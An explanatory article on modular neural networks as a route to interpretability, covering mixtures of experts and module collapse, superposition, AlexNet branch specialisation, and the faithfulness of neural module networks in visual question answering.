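# Modular and Clustered Neural Networks as a Route to Transparency

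## What a module is and why it might make a network readable

A modular neural network can be divided into parts, called modules, that a person can study, remove or describe one at a time. Researchers are interested in such networks because nobody writes the program that a neural network runs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, without showing anyone how the network produces them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the job as three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposals. A bad choice of parts undermines the other two steps, and researchers still do not agree on how to choose the parts.

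### Neurons, layers and blocks

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU). The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs, and a deep network stacks layers so that the activations of one become the inputs of the next. Many image networks use convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. Researchers usually count the output of one filter, called a channel, as one neuron.

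Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. The feed-forward block uses one set of weights to expand the token's list into a longer one, with one number per neuron, and a second set to shrink it back. The model then adds the result to the original list. Most attempts to make language models modular divide the feed-forward block into modules.

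### The transparency argument

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) argues that people who analyse a modular system can inspect what each module does, then combine those accounts into an account of the whole. This might make a large network readable, because nobody can hold a billion weights in mind but a person might manage twenty short descriptions and a diagram of how the modules connect.

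Dividing a network into modules makes it readable only if the modules interact little and each is simple enough to describe. If they interact heavily, a description of one module leaves out most of what influences it. And if a network of ten billion weights were divided into ten completely isolated modules of equal size, each would still have a billion weights and be opaque.

These premises are hard to satisfy together. The whole network, treated as one module, has no other modules to interact with, but it is too complex to describe. A single neuron is about as small as a part can be, but it may exchange signals with hundreds of others. Useful modules would have to be somewhere between these sizes, and a given network may not have any.

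"Interact little" is also ambiguous, because a small amount of information can have a large effect. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) trained small networks on pairs of handwritten digits, where the digit to report depends on whether the two are both odd, both even or mixed. A module that reads one digit needs only one bit from the module that reads the other, namely whether that other digit is odd. This is about the least two modules can interact, but the bit still determines which digit is the right answer.

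### Where modules come from

Some modules exist because a designer put them there. The best-known design of this kind is the mixture of experts, which replaces one block with several parallel subnetworks (the experts) and adds a small router that computes from the input how much each expert counts. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for input $x$, and $g_i(x)$ is the router's weight for that expert, the output of the layer is

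$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The router's weights are normally positive and add up to one. If none of them is zero, all $N$ experts have to run on every input. Top-k routing avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest weights, setting the rest to zero and usually rescaling the remaining weights so they add up to one. For example, if there are eight experts, $k$ is 2, and the two largest weights are 0.5 and 0.3, rescaling turns them into 0.625 and 0.375, and the other six experts do not run. The model stores eight experts but runs only two for each input, which is the main attraction for people who build large models. In a transformer, the router repeats this choice for every token at every mixture-of-experts layer.

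Transparency is at most a side benefit, though some researchers do claim it. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, class mixtures of experts among the designs that are interpretable by construction, since the router's choices leave a traceable path. The path records which expert ran. It does not tell anyone what the expert did. Training can also go wrong in a way that leaves no useful path to trace: an expert that gets more inputs early on improves faster, so the router sends it still more, until one or a few experts handle nearly everything. Researchers call this module collapse. (In the first versions, from 1991, the training rule made experts compete for examples.)

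A second approach changes the training but not the architecture, for instance by giving each neuron a position in space and penalising long connections. A third looks for modules in a network that has already been trained. Filan and colleagues group neurons by their weights and score the grouping by its normalised cut, or n-cut, which is low when the connections between groups carry little weight. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead sort the neurons of an entire language model by function, and at the same time find the topics of text that go with each group.

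The evidence needed for a module depends on whether it was built into the network or found after training. A built-in module has a definite boundary, but its function is unknown. Although searching a trained network for modules doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the search doesn't change the network, clustering algorithms return clusters from almost anything, so researchers also need evidence that the boundaries are real.

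### Structure without function, and the reverse

The word "module" has two meanings. A structural module is a group of neurons connected strongly to one another and weakly to the rest, and the weights alone are enough to determine whether a group qualifies. A functional module is a set of neurons or weights that does an identifiable job, which researchers can establish only by observing the network's behaviour.

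The way a network's neurons are connected may not show how they divide the work. Suppose a network has to tell whether a photograph contains a dog and whether it was taken at night. Its hidden neurons could form two groups with no weights between them, where each group works out both answers rather badly and the output averages the two. The groups are completely separate, but neither is a "dog module". Now suppose instead that some neurons deal only with dogs and others only with darkness, but strong weights run from the darkness neurons to the dog neurons in cancelling pairs, with +5 from one neuron and −5 from another that always fires at the same strength. No signal gets through, so the jobs are entirely separate, but an algorithm that groups neurons by the size of the weights between them would still find a single densely connected group.

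Both cases occur in practice. Béna and Goodman gave each of two 25-neuron modules its own digit and varied the share of possible connections between them. They measured how modular the structure was with $Q$, a standard score that runs from 0 to 0.5 for two equal modules. Even when $Q$ was above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist, the modules specialised only weakly in their own digits. Specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. The networks were tiny and the task was artificial, but the experimenters had made the task easy to divide, which makes the weak specialisation harder to dismiss.

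Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) describe the reverse case in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at the next time step, on 11 cognitive tasks. They then picked two tasks that share no computation and tried to disable one without harming the other. In networks with the tanh activation function, switching off chosen neurons gave a selective damage score of 0.00. When they first rotated the space of activations and switched off directions in it, the score rose to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. In networks with the softplus activation function, switching off single neurons already scored 0.59.

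Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose one has the activation $a + b$ and the other $a - b$, where $a$ serves one task and $b$ the other. Both neurons serve both tasks, but half their sum is $a$ and half their difference is $b$, so a researcher can remove either quantity and keep the other. The search starts from two tasks the researcher has already named, so it can only confirm modules that the researcher already suspects. Saha and colleagues report similar separations in vision and language models, of content from style and of grammar from meaning. Their evidence is weaker because it rests on which items are neighbours in each subspace, and no one tested the separations by disabling anything.

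### Why single neurons are poor units

Looking for modules is necessary largely because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Studying the network's other ready-made parts instead does not help much. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, are also polysemantic, and that whole layers appear too coarse.

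The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

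Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so when one feature is active, its neighbours also appear slightly active. This interference does little harm as long as features are seldom active together, and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of it. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network with many rare features therefore benefits from packing in more features than it has dimensions, which produces polysemantic neurons.

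How far this carries over to large models is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models, and Sharkey and colleagues in 2025 still considered it unsettled whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful. If the hypothesis does hold, neurons will be hard to sort into separate groups, because a neuron with several jobs would belong in several groups.

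### AlexNet's two halves

The first well-known sign that larger units might form by themselves appeared by accident in AlexNet, the image classifier that helped set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Its designers trained it on two graphics cards, so they split the first two layers into halves that could not exchange information until after the second layer. In the first layer, one half learned mostly black-and-white edge filters and the other mostly detectors of broad patches of colour, although the designers had not specified this division and the network had no router.

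*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that the same split returns when AlexNet is trained again, in other architectures with two early branches, and on a different set of photographs. The paper also found clearer cases deeper inside InceptionV1, an image network whose layers have four parallel branches. In one layer, all 9 neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour were in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related neurons were in a branch with 96 of 480. Voss and colleagues calculated that the odds of this by chance are below one in $10^8$ for the first layer and one in $10^{20}$ for the second. Those branches use larger filters than their neighbours, which might explain some of the grouping, but the two branches have the same filter size and different specialities.

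They guess that the cause is a feedback loop, in which the early part of a branch benefits from forming features that the later part can use, and the later part builds on those features. The branches may also just expose a division that would exist without them. In a version of InceptionV1 whose first two convolutional layers have no branches, the main pattern in the sizes of the weights between those layers also separates colour from black and white. In AlexNet's later layers, however, they saw only dozens of small clusters and could not be confident that these were more than noise.

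### Four questions to ask of any module

1. **Are the parts separate?** In AlexNet's first two layers they are, by construction. Elsewhere somebody has to measure it, in the weights or in behaviour.

2. **Is the part necessary or sufficient for something?** The usual test is ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what it can no longer do. If a skill disappears with the module, the module was necessary for it. If the skill survives when everything else is off, the module was sufficient. The answers can differ: where two modules duplicate each other, each may be sufficient and neither necessary. Removing a part that everything relies on wrecks every skill at once and says little about its own job. A double dissociation is stronger evidence, where removing A harms only the first task and removing B only the second, though Béna and Goodman point to work in neuroscience showing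 that even this can mislead if it rests on single lesions. Voss and colleagues report no ablations, so for AlexNet the question is open.

3. **Can a person name its job truthfully?** Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an ideal modular network in which the overall task needs every sub-task, only one group of neurons performs each sub-task, and no group performs more than one. A short label is safe in that case. In real networks, "colour" may describe what a module does on the images someone happened to look at, and leave out the rest.

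4. **What does the modularity cost in performance?** The fair comparison is with an ordinary network trained at the same expense. Sharkey and colleagues found that many attempts to force interpretable activations were not competitive, and let superposition creep back in as well. Gao and colleagues, a year later, are more hopeful that large models can have a readable structure and remain competitive, but they too list a price for each family of designs. For mixtures of experts it is the added complexity of routing, which can make training harder and limit what the model can express.

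## Gated experts on the what-and-where task

The mixture of experts was first developed to reduce interference. When a single network learns two different jobs, the weight changes that help with one often harm the other. Two papers from 1991 used separate networks instead, and training determined which network learned which job. *Task decomposition through competition in a modular connectionist architecture* (Jacobs, Jordan and Barto) tested this on a vision task with two obvious parts. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues) introduced a training rule that makes the experts compete for examples.

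### Nine objects in nine places

The vision task imitates the brain, which handles what an object is and where it is in separate pathways. Jacobs and Jordan applied the competitive rule to this task in a companion paper, *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. Each image showed one of nine objects at one of nine places on a simulated retina, and an extra input specified whether the network should report the object or the place. That makes 81 images and 162 combinations of image and question.

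Three experts received the image and the task label. One had 36 hidden neurons (neurons between input and output), another had 18, and the third had none. An expert with no hidden neurons can only take weighted sums of the pixels, but for these images that is enough to find the place. The gate (the older papers' term for the router) received only the task label.

Jacobs and Jordan report that one of the large experts, which have hidden neurons, always learned the "what" task, and the expert without hidden neurons always learned the "where" task, although they don't say how many times they ran the experiment. Training could instead have left one large expert doing both tasks, or given one task to each of the large experts.

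The result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the task label already separated the two tasks for the gate. The gate only had to learn to send the two labels to different experts, and which expert suited which task. It had more to learn in a second experiment in the same paper, where six experts were trained to move a simulated robot arm carrying various payloads. The gate received each payload's name but not its mass, and it still learned to assign different experts to light, medium and heavy payloads.

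### The competitive loss

The obvious way to train a mixture is to blend the experts' outputs and penalise the error of the blend. If $d$ is the desired output, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ the gate's weight for it, the loss on one example is

$$E = \Big\|d - \sum_i p_i\,o_i\Big\|^2$$

If the right answer is 1 and the gate gives equal weight to two experts that output 3 and −1, the blend is 1 and the loss is zero, although each expert is wrong by 2. Experts trained this way learn to cancel one another's errors, so it may not be possible to describe sensibly what each does alone.

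Jacobs and colleagues instead make every expert aim at the whole answer:

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_i\|^2}$$

The formula comes from a simple probabilistic model of the data, in which the gate picks expert $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the right answer is that expert's output plus Gaussian noise. Up to a constant, $E$ is the negative log of the probability of the right answer under this model.

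To get the training rule, write $a_i$ for $e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_i\|^2}$. The derivative of $a_i$ with respect to $o_i$ is $a_i(d - o_i)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial o_i} = -h_i\,(d - o_i), \qquad h_i = \frac{p_i\,a_i}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

The number $h_i$ is the expert's responsibility for the example, which is the probability, given the answer, that expert $i$ produced it. Responsibilities add up to one. Training moves each expert's output towards the target in proportion to its error times its responsibility. The gate computes its weights by applying the softmax function to a score $s_i$ for each expert ($p_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$), and a similar calculation gives $\partial E/\partial s_i = -(h_i - p_i)$. Training therefore raises the score of any expert whose responsibility is larger than its current weight.

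If two experts have equal gate weights and squared errors of 0.2 and 1.8, then $a_1 = e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$ and $a_2 = e^{-0.9} \approx 0.407$, and the responsibilities are about 0.69 and 0.31. The better expert's error therefore counts more than twice as much as the other's. For now, the worse expert's output still gets the larger push because it has more error to correct. Its push is 0.31 × 1.34 ≈ 0.42, compared with 0.69 × 0.45 ≈ 0.31 for the better expert.

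If the gate's weights for inputs of this kind then move to 0.69 and 0.31 while the errors stay the same, the new responsibilities are 0.83 and 0.17. The pushes become 0.37 and 0.23, so the better expert now learns more. Another round brings the responsibilities to 0.92 and 0.08. In this way, an expert with a small early advantage on one kind of input can become almost solely responsible for it.

Jacobs and colleagues also considered a simpler competitive loss, $\sum_i p_i\|d - o_i\|^2$, which works but trains poorly at first because it adjusts the worst expert fastest when the gate weights are equal. The logarithmic loss adjusts the best expert fastest as long as every expert's error is greater than 1, which is common early in training.

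### Four vowels

Jacobs and colleagues tested the rule on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, including children. They represented each recording by two numbers, the first and second formants (resonant frequencies of the vocal tract). The vowels form two overlapping pairs, [i] with [I] and [a] with [A]. Each expert could divide the plot of the two formants with only one straight line.

They compared mixtures of 4 or 8 such experts with ordinary networks that had 6 or 12 hidden neurons and a similar number of weights, training on 50 speakers and testing on the other 25. Over 25 runs of each, every system classified 88% of the training examples and 90% of the test examples correctly. The mixtures of 4 and 8 experts reached the target error after an average of 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the training data, about half as many as the 2,209 and 2,435 for the networks with 6 and 12 hidden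 neurons.

The division of labour was easy to see. In the plotted run, one expert learned to separate [i] from [I], while two others shared the boundary between [a] and [A], which is slightly curved, so two straight lines fit it better than one. The other five of the eight experts did nothing. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with gate weights of practically zero. This is efficient for a problem that needs only three lines, but nothing in the loss guarantees that the idle experts are unnecessary.

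*Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, an informal re-run, reports the same kind of split, with higher average test accuracy than an ordinary network of equal size. It did not reproduce the halving of training time, which was the main advantage claimed in 1991. The re-run is weak evidence either way, but the readable split seems to be a more reliable finding than the speedup.

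### The case for inspection

We can read the gate's choices directly, and each expert has a smaller task than the whole network. Both advantages were greatest in the vowel experiment, because each expert was a single line and the whole system fit on one plot.

Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021), in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, add debugging as a practical use. If a mixture misclassifies a 7, the gate may have picked an expert that never learned sevens, or it may have picked the right expert, which then failed. The two faults need different repairs, but a person can tell them apart only if each expert handles a definite part of the task. The argument therefore depends on the gate dividing the task cleanly, and Krishnamurthy and Watkins checked whether it does.

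### Digits, sandals and shirts

The first experiment used points in a plane belonging to six classes, which a mixture of linear experts had to tell apart. Of the four training rules, only one consistently sent each class to a single expert. Surprisingly, it was the blended loss, which Jacobs and colleagues had rejected because it made experts too dependent on one another. A competitive loss did not separate the classes this way reliably, but it was the simpler weighted sum of squared errors, so the experiment did not directly test the logarithmic loss of 1991.

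Krishnamurthy and Watkins therefore used the blended loss for their harder experiments. They trained five small convolutional experts on about 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted how many test images of each digit went to each expert. An even split would have given each expert two digits. The mixture classified the digits well but used only three experts, and one of those received most of the images. The mixture also split the images of some digits, such as 7 and 9, between two experts.

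Next they combined six digits with six kinds of clothing from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and trained a mixture of six experts on the combined set. One expert handled both sandals and the digit 4, whereas a person would separate the digits from the clothes.

Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether the strange split from joint training was more accurate than one they chose themselves. They trained each expert on a chosen pair of digits, froze the experts, and trained a gate to use them. Then they froze that gate and trained fresh experts behind it, and did the same with a gate from ordinary joint training. Averaged over five runs, the test error was 8% with the chosen pairs and 12% with the split from joint training. For digits and clothes together, the errors were 10% and 15%, respectively.

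So joint training missed a division that was both tidier and better. But a gate that sorts digits into five pairs does much of the classification itself, and each expert only has to choose between two answers. The gate's first hidden layer had 128 neurons and each expert's had 5, so some of the improvement may come from moving work into the larger network rather than from the tidier division. In the extreme case, which Krishnamurthy and Watkins list as a separate failure, each expert gives the same answer to every input and the gate does all the classifying, so a label such as "the expert for fours" would be true but almost useless.

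They suspect that the feedback behind module collapse is the cause. When they gave two experts different learning rates, the faster one took over more and more of the examples, leaving few for the slower one. The same feedback produced specialists in the vowel experiment because each active expert became better than the others at one kind of input rather than at all of them.

### Rules with a known right answer

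On digits, the "right" division is partly a matter of taste. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this by generating data from explicit rules. In their simplest task the network receives two random numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a rule label $c$, and has to output $\alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$, where each rule has its own pair of coefficients. They used between 2 and 32 rules and always as many modules as rules, so a perfect division gives each rule its own module. Other tasks did the same for attention blocks and recurrent networks. They trained about 20,000 models of four types:

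- a single network with no modules;
- a modular network whose gate weights depend on the numbers and the rule label;
- a modular network whose gate weights depend only on the rule label;
- a modular network with the perfect assignment wired in.

They measured collapse and specialisation separately. If $p(m)$ is the share of the work that goes to module $m$ and there are $R$ rules, their worst-case collapse score is

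$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

One score is 0 when all modules do equal work and 1 when at least one does nothing. A specialisation score, $1 - I/\log R$, uses the mutual information $I$ between rules and modules, which is how much you can learn about which module runs from knowing the rule. A score of 0 means perfect specialisation. Two other scores measure how far the table of rules against modules is from a one-to-one matching, and how well the modules' workloads follow changes in how often each rule appears.

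For example, suppose there are four rules and four modules. Two modules handle one rule each, a third handles two, and the fourth is idle. The collapse score is 1, the worst possible, but the specialisation score is a fairly good 0.25, because each rule goes to a single module. If the gate instead weighted all modules equally on every input, the collapse score would be 0, the best possible, but the specialisation score would be 1, the worst, because the gate would not assign different rules to different modules.

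The networks with the perfect assignment performed best in most comparisons, so specialisation helped, particularly with many rules. The ordinary modular networks usually outperformed the single network too, but often only slightly. They also collapsed and specialised poorly, and both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. With only a few rules, the single network was sometimes better.

The gate that depended only on the rule label most resembles the gate in the what-and-where experiment, which also received only a label. The rule-label gate did slightly better than the ordinary modular gate but still collapsed, especially when there were many rules. The 1991 task had only two jobs, so its clean result may have depended on that small number, although Mittal and colleagues trained on blended outputs and did not try the competitive loss. They also did not tune the training settings,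 so better settings might narrow the gap.

### Remedies for collapse

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, addressed collapse by changing how training assigns examples to modules. Each training example keeps a current choice of modules. To update it, the algorithm draws ten alternatives from the gate (which they call a controller) and keeps the choice that best combines a high probability of the right answer with a high probability under the gate. It then trains the modules and the gate on these assignments for 15 steps before reassigning any examples. Kirsch and colleagues found that enough training between reassignments was essential, and that with it they needed no extra penalty to keep all the modules in use.

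They tracked two entropies, which measure how spread out the gate's probabilities are. The first is computed for each input and then averaged, and it is low when the gate puts most of its probability on one module. The second is computed after averaging the probabilities over a batch, and it is high when many modules are used. In a test with two modules and two clusters of points, one to be rotated and the other rescaled, each module came to handle one cluster. The first entropy fell to zero and the second settled near $\log 2$.

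On the Penn Treebank, 0.9 million words of English text, they trained small recurrent networks to predict the next word and scored them by perplexity (lower is better). Running one module chosen from 15 gave 229.7, compared with 247.4 for one fixed module and 241.3 for three fixed modules, which do three times the computation. Running three modules chosen from 15 was worse than running one, at 246.5. All the modules were in use at the end of training. Some ran mainly on numerals, at the start of a sentence, or after the word "the".

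A person can name those jobs, but the evidence for them is a table of example contexts for a few of the 15 modules. Kirsch and colleagues did not switch any module off to see whether the network got worse at numerals. The method also did not transfer well to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It raised accuracy on the training images but not on new ones, because the gate overfitted to particular features. When Krishnamurthy and Watkins applied a single-layer version to their six classes of points, it did not always split them cleanly.

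A more common remedy, which Shazeer and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds a penalty for uneven use. It sums each expert's gate weights over a batch and divides the standard deviation of these totals by their mean. With five experts, the result ranges from 0 when they share the inputs equally to 2 when one expert takes them all. On MNIST, the penalty evened out the work, but Krishnamurthy and Watkins found that sevens now went to experts 1 and 2, and twos to experts 2 and 3. This split was better than before but not as clean as the chosen pairs.

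Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried two further remedies in 2023. One is a similarity penalty, which discourages the gate from sending very different images to the same expert, with difference measured pixel by pixel. The other is an attentive gate, which sets the weights using what each expert computes from the image. They tested combinations of these with 20 experts on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. The table gives their results for the run with the lowest training error out of five. The effective number of experts is $2^H$, where $H$ is the batch entropy in bits, and it equals 20 if all experts are used equally. The last column is the mutual information between image class and expert, which can be at most 4.32 bits.

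| Training method | Test error | Experts in effective use | Class–expert information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 46.0% | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| With evenness penalty | 48.3% | 15.8 | 4.18 |
| With similarity penalty | 45.7% | 2.4 | 1.42 |
| Attentive gate | 45.0% | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| Attentive gate, evenness penalty | 44.7% | 17.6 | 3.68 |
| Attentive gate, similarity penalty | 45.1% | 10.2 | 3.12 |

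Only the evenness penalty reliably prevents collapse on this task. Used alone, it also gives the most consistent sorting of classes, but the highest error in the table. The similarity penalty leaves the ordinary mixture almost as collapsed as before. It looked better on MNIST, where it matched or beat the evenness penalty on error, and with 15 experts it left some unused instead of spreading the ten digits over all of them.

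The attentive gate combined with the evenness penalty has the lowest error and uses nearly all the experts, but it has to run every expert to choose between them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to avoid this extra computation by training an ordinary gate to work with the already trained experts. This did not increase the error on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, the error rose to 53.1% for the model trained with the evenness penalty and 48.2% for the one trained with the similarity penalty.

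High class–expert information also doesn't mean that a person could name each expert's function. An expert that handles only sandals and fours scores as well as one that handles only sandals and boots, provided that both classes always go to it. None of these measures distinguishes a sensible grouping from an arbitrary one that the gate applies consistently. In these experiments, only the pairs that Krishnamurthy and her colleagues chose themselves were sensible by design. They advise training the experts on the sub-tasks first when these are known, but then the network doesn't discover the sub-tasks itself.

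## Neural module networks for questions about images

The modules in a neural module network have names from the start, whereas the role of each expert in a mixture of experts has to be worked out after training. In *Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) designed such a network for visual question answering, where a system receives a picture and a question such as "What color is the truck?" and gives a short answer. The network draws on a stock of small modules, such as one for finding trucks and one for naming colours. A grammatical parser, rather than a learned gate, chooses the modules for each question and decides how they connect, an arrangement called the question's layout.

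### From question to answer

The preprint of the paper, *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), describes five types of module. Most of them exchange heatmaps, which give every position in the picture a score. Later papers use simpler names for the types:

| Module | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| `find[red]` | image | heatmap of red things |
| `relate[above]` | heatmap | heatmap shifted upwards |
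| `and` | two heatmaps | heatmap of where they agree |
| `describe[color]` | image and heatmap | answer |
| `exists` or `count` | heatmap | answer |

Take the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" The parser works out which words depend on which, and the system drops words such as "a". Fixed rules then turn the remaining structure into a layout. Words at the ends of the structure become `find` modules, words in the middle become `relate` or `and`, and the top becomes `exists` for a yes/no question and `describe` for every other type. The result is:

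`exists(and(find[red], relate[above](find[circle])))`

Suppose the picture shows a red square at the top, a blue circle in the middle and a red triangle at the bottom. With invented but plausible numbers, the network would run like this:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid, with a list of numbers (features) for each position.
2. `find[red]` computes a weighted sum of the features at each position. Its heatmap, from top to bottom, is 0.9, 0.1, 0.8.
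3. `find[circle]` does the same with its own weights and gets 0.1, 0.9, 0.1.
4. `relate[above]` receives only the circle heatmap. It passes it through two layers of neurons, which move the high score up one place, giving 0.9, 0.1, 0.
5. `and` multiplies this by the red heatmap, position by position, and gets 0.81, 0.01, 0.
6. `exists` receives only the last heatmap. The largest score is high, so it answers "yes".

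The triangle is excluded because it isn't above the circle. If the square were green, the top score in the red heatmap would be about 0.1, the largest product would be 0.09, and the answer would be "no".

The multiplication in step 5 comes from the team's follow-up, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016). In the original version, `and` also had to learn how to combine its inputs. In the follow-up, `describe` computes the weighted average $\sum_k h_k w_k$, where $h_k$ is the heatmap's score at position $k$ and $w_k$ is the list of features there. It then feeds this average to a small network that picks the answer.

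Training uses only pictures, questions and correct answers. The training data doesn't mark where the circles are, or even specify that `find[circle]` should look for circles. Andreas and colleagues call the labels "a notational convenience" and point out that `and` isn't fixed to compute an overlap. Reuse pushes the modules towards the functions their names describe. In the team's slides on *Neural Module Networks*, the same circle module serves both the question above and "What color is the shape right of a circle?" It has the same weights in both networks, so its heatmap has to be useful in both.

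The parser runs `find[circle]` whenever a question mentions a circle, so module collapse can't happen here in its usual form, though a module can still run every time without contributing to the answer.

### Shapes and photographs

Most questions in existing datasets needed only one or two steps, so Andreas and colleagues made a harder set called SHAPES, with 244 yes/no questions about 15,616 simple pictures. Always giving the more common answer scores 63.0%. An ordinary network that combined image features with an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the question word by word) scored 65.3%, and the module network scored 90.6%. The module network also handled longer questions than it had trained on. When the training set left out all questions that need six modules, the network answered 89.7% of those questions correctly, compared with 85.2% when the training set included them. The modules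 evidently behaved consistently enough to work in unfamiliar layouts.

The modules did less well on photographs. On VQA, a dataset of more than 200,000 images with questions written by people, the full system scored 55.1%, one point above the best earlier result. But the full system blended the modules' answer with that of an LSTM that used only the question. This helps with questions like "What color is the bear?", where "brown" is a good guess whatever the picture shows. On the development test, the full system scored 54.8%, the modules without the LSTM scored 42.7%, and an LSTM given only the question scored 48.8%.

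The readable part of the system did worse alone than a guesser with no access to the image, which is awkward for the transparency argument. Andreas and colleagues attribute the poor results on yes/no questions to overfitting, but the modules alone also did worse on the other kinds of question. When the LSTM is included, it can change the answer, and the layout does not show its contribution.

The follow-up replaced the fixed rules with a small network that learned to choose among candidate layouts. This version scored 59.4%, compared with 58.7% for the fixed layouts and 58.9% for an ordinary attention network. So in 2016, modular networks were about as accurate on photographs as an ordinary attention network.

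### Why the design looks transparent

A layout reads like a short program, and a person can spot some mistakes in it before the network runs. Andreas and colleagues mention the question "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?", which the parser reduced to `be(people, likely)`, omitting the work day. The heatmaps allow another check. If the system gives the wrong colour for a necktie, a person can look at whether `describe[color]` received a heatmap centred on the tie or on the wall behind it.

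Both checks assume that the module names describe what the modules do, and the early evidence for the names was mostly a few pictures. The researchers were fairly open about this. A footnote in the follow-up says that the behaviour of the basic functions "is itself unknown". *Learning to Reason* (2017), which also trained layouts and modules together, names its modules partly by their "potential functionality".

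### Do the modules do what their names say?

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested the names. They call a network module-wise faithful if each module's output is what a person would expect from its name. Their main visual test used NLVR2, where the system sees two photographs and has to judge whether a sentence about them is true. For "All the dogs are black", the layout counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the totals:

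`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

In the paper's opening example, the network correctly answers "false", but `find[dogs]` misses one of the dogs. That module has merged finding with filtering, so a person who trusted the program would misunderstand how the network got its answer.

An object detector proposed 36 boxes per image, and each module gave every box a probability. Experts drew the correct boxes for 536 examples. A proposed box matched a drawn one if the area they shared was more than half of the area they covered together, and a module selected a box if it gave it a probability above 0.5. Precision $P$ is the share of selected boxes that match a drawn box, and recall $R$ is the share of drawn boxes that the module found. The faithfulness score combines them:

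$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Subramanian and colleagues computed this for each example and averaged the results. The highest possible average was 0.89 because the detector's boxes don't always fit the objects. They also gave the network the correct layouts, so parser errors could not lower the score.

With an ordinary trainable counting module, the network was 71.2% accurate and its faithfulness was 0.11. Only about 7% of the boxes the modules selected, pooled across all examples, were correct. In one example, `find` produced meaningless probabilities, but `count` still returned the right number, three.

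This version of the counting module, Layer-count, was part of the problem. It receives the image features as well as the probabilities, so it can find the objects itself, and training then puts little pressure on `find` to do so. Sum-count just adds up the probabilities and has no weights to train, so training can improve the count only by improving the modules below it. However, it counts an object twice if two boxes overlap, and it counts twenty boxes at 5% each as one object. Graph-count is a compromise with fewer than 300 weights. It learns to ignore overlapping and unlikely boxes but doesn't receive the image features.

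Subramanian and colleagues also tried pretraining `find` and `filter` on simpler questions, such as "Are there any red cars?", with the correct boxes supplied. Another change was to hide the rest of the sentence from each module. The network uses LXMERT, a transformer that processes sentence and image together, so the representation of "llamas" can also carry information about the word "eating" next to it. In one example, `find[llamas]` selected no llamas, presumably because it was selecting only eating llamas and there were none. With the other words hidden, it selected the llamas.

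| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness, all modules | Faithfulness, `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count, words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Graph-count, pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

LXMERT without any modules reached 71.7% accuracy, three percentage points more than the most faithful version, whose faithfulness score was still only about half the maximum. The exact faithfulness scores depend on a strict rule that penalises a module when its box overlaps the right object slightly too little. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalising partial overlaps, the lowest score rose from 0.11 to 0.25 and the highest from 0.47 to 0.62.

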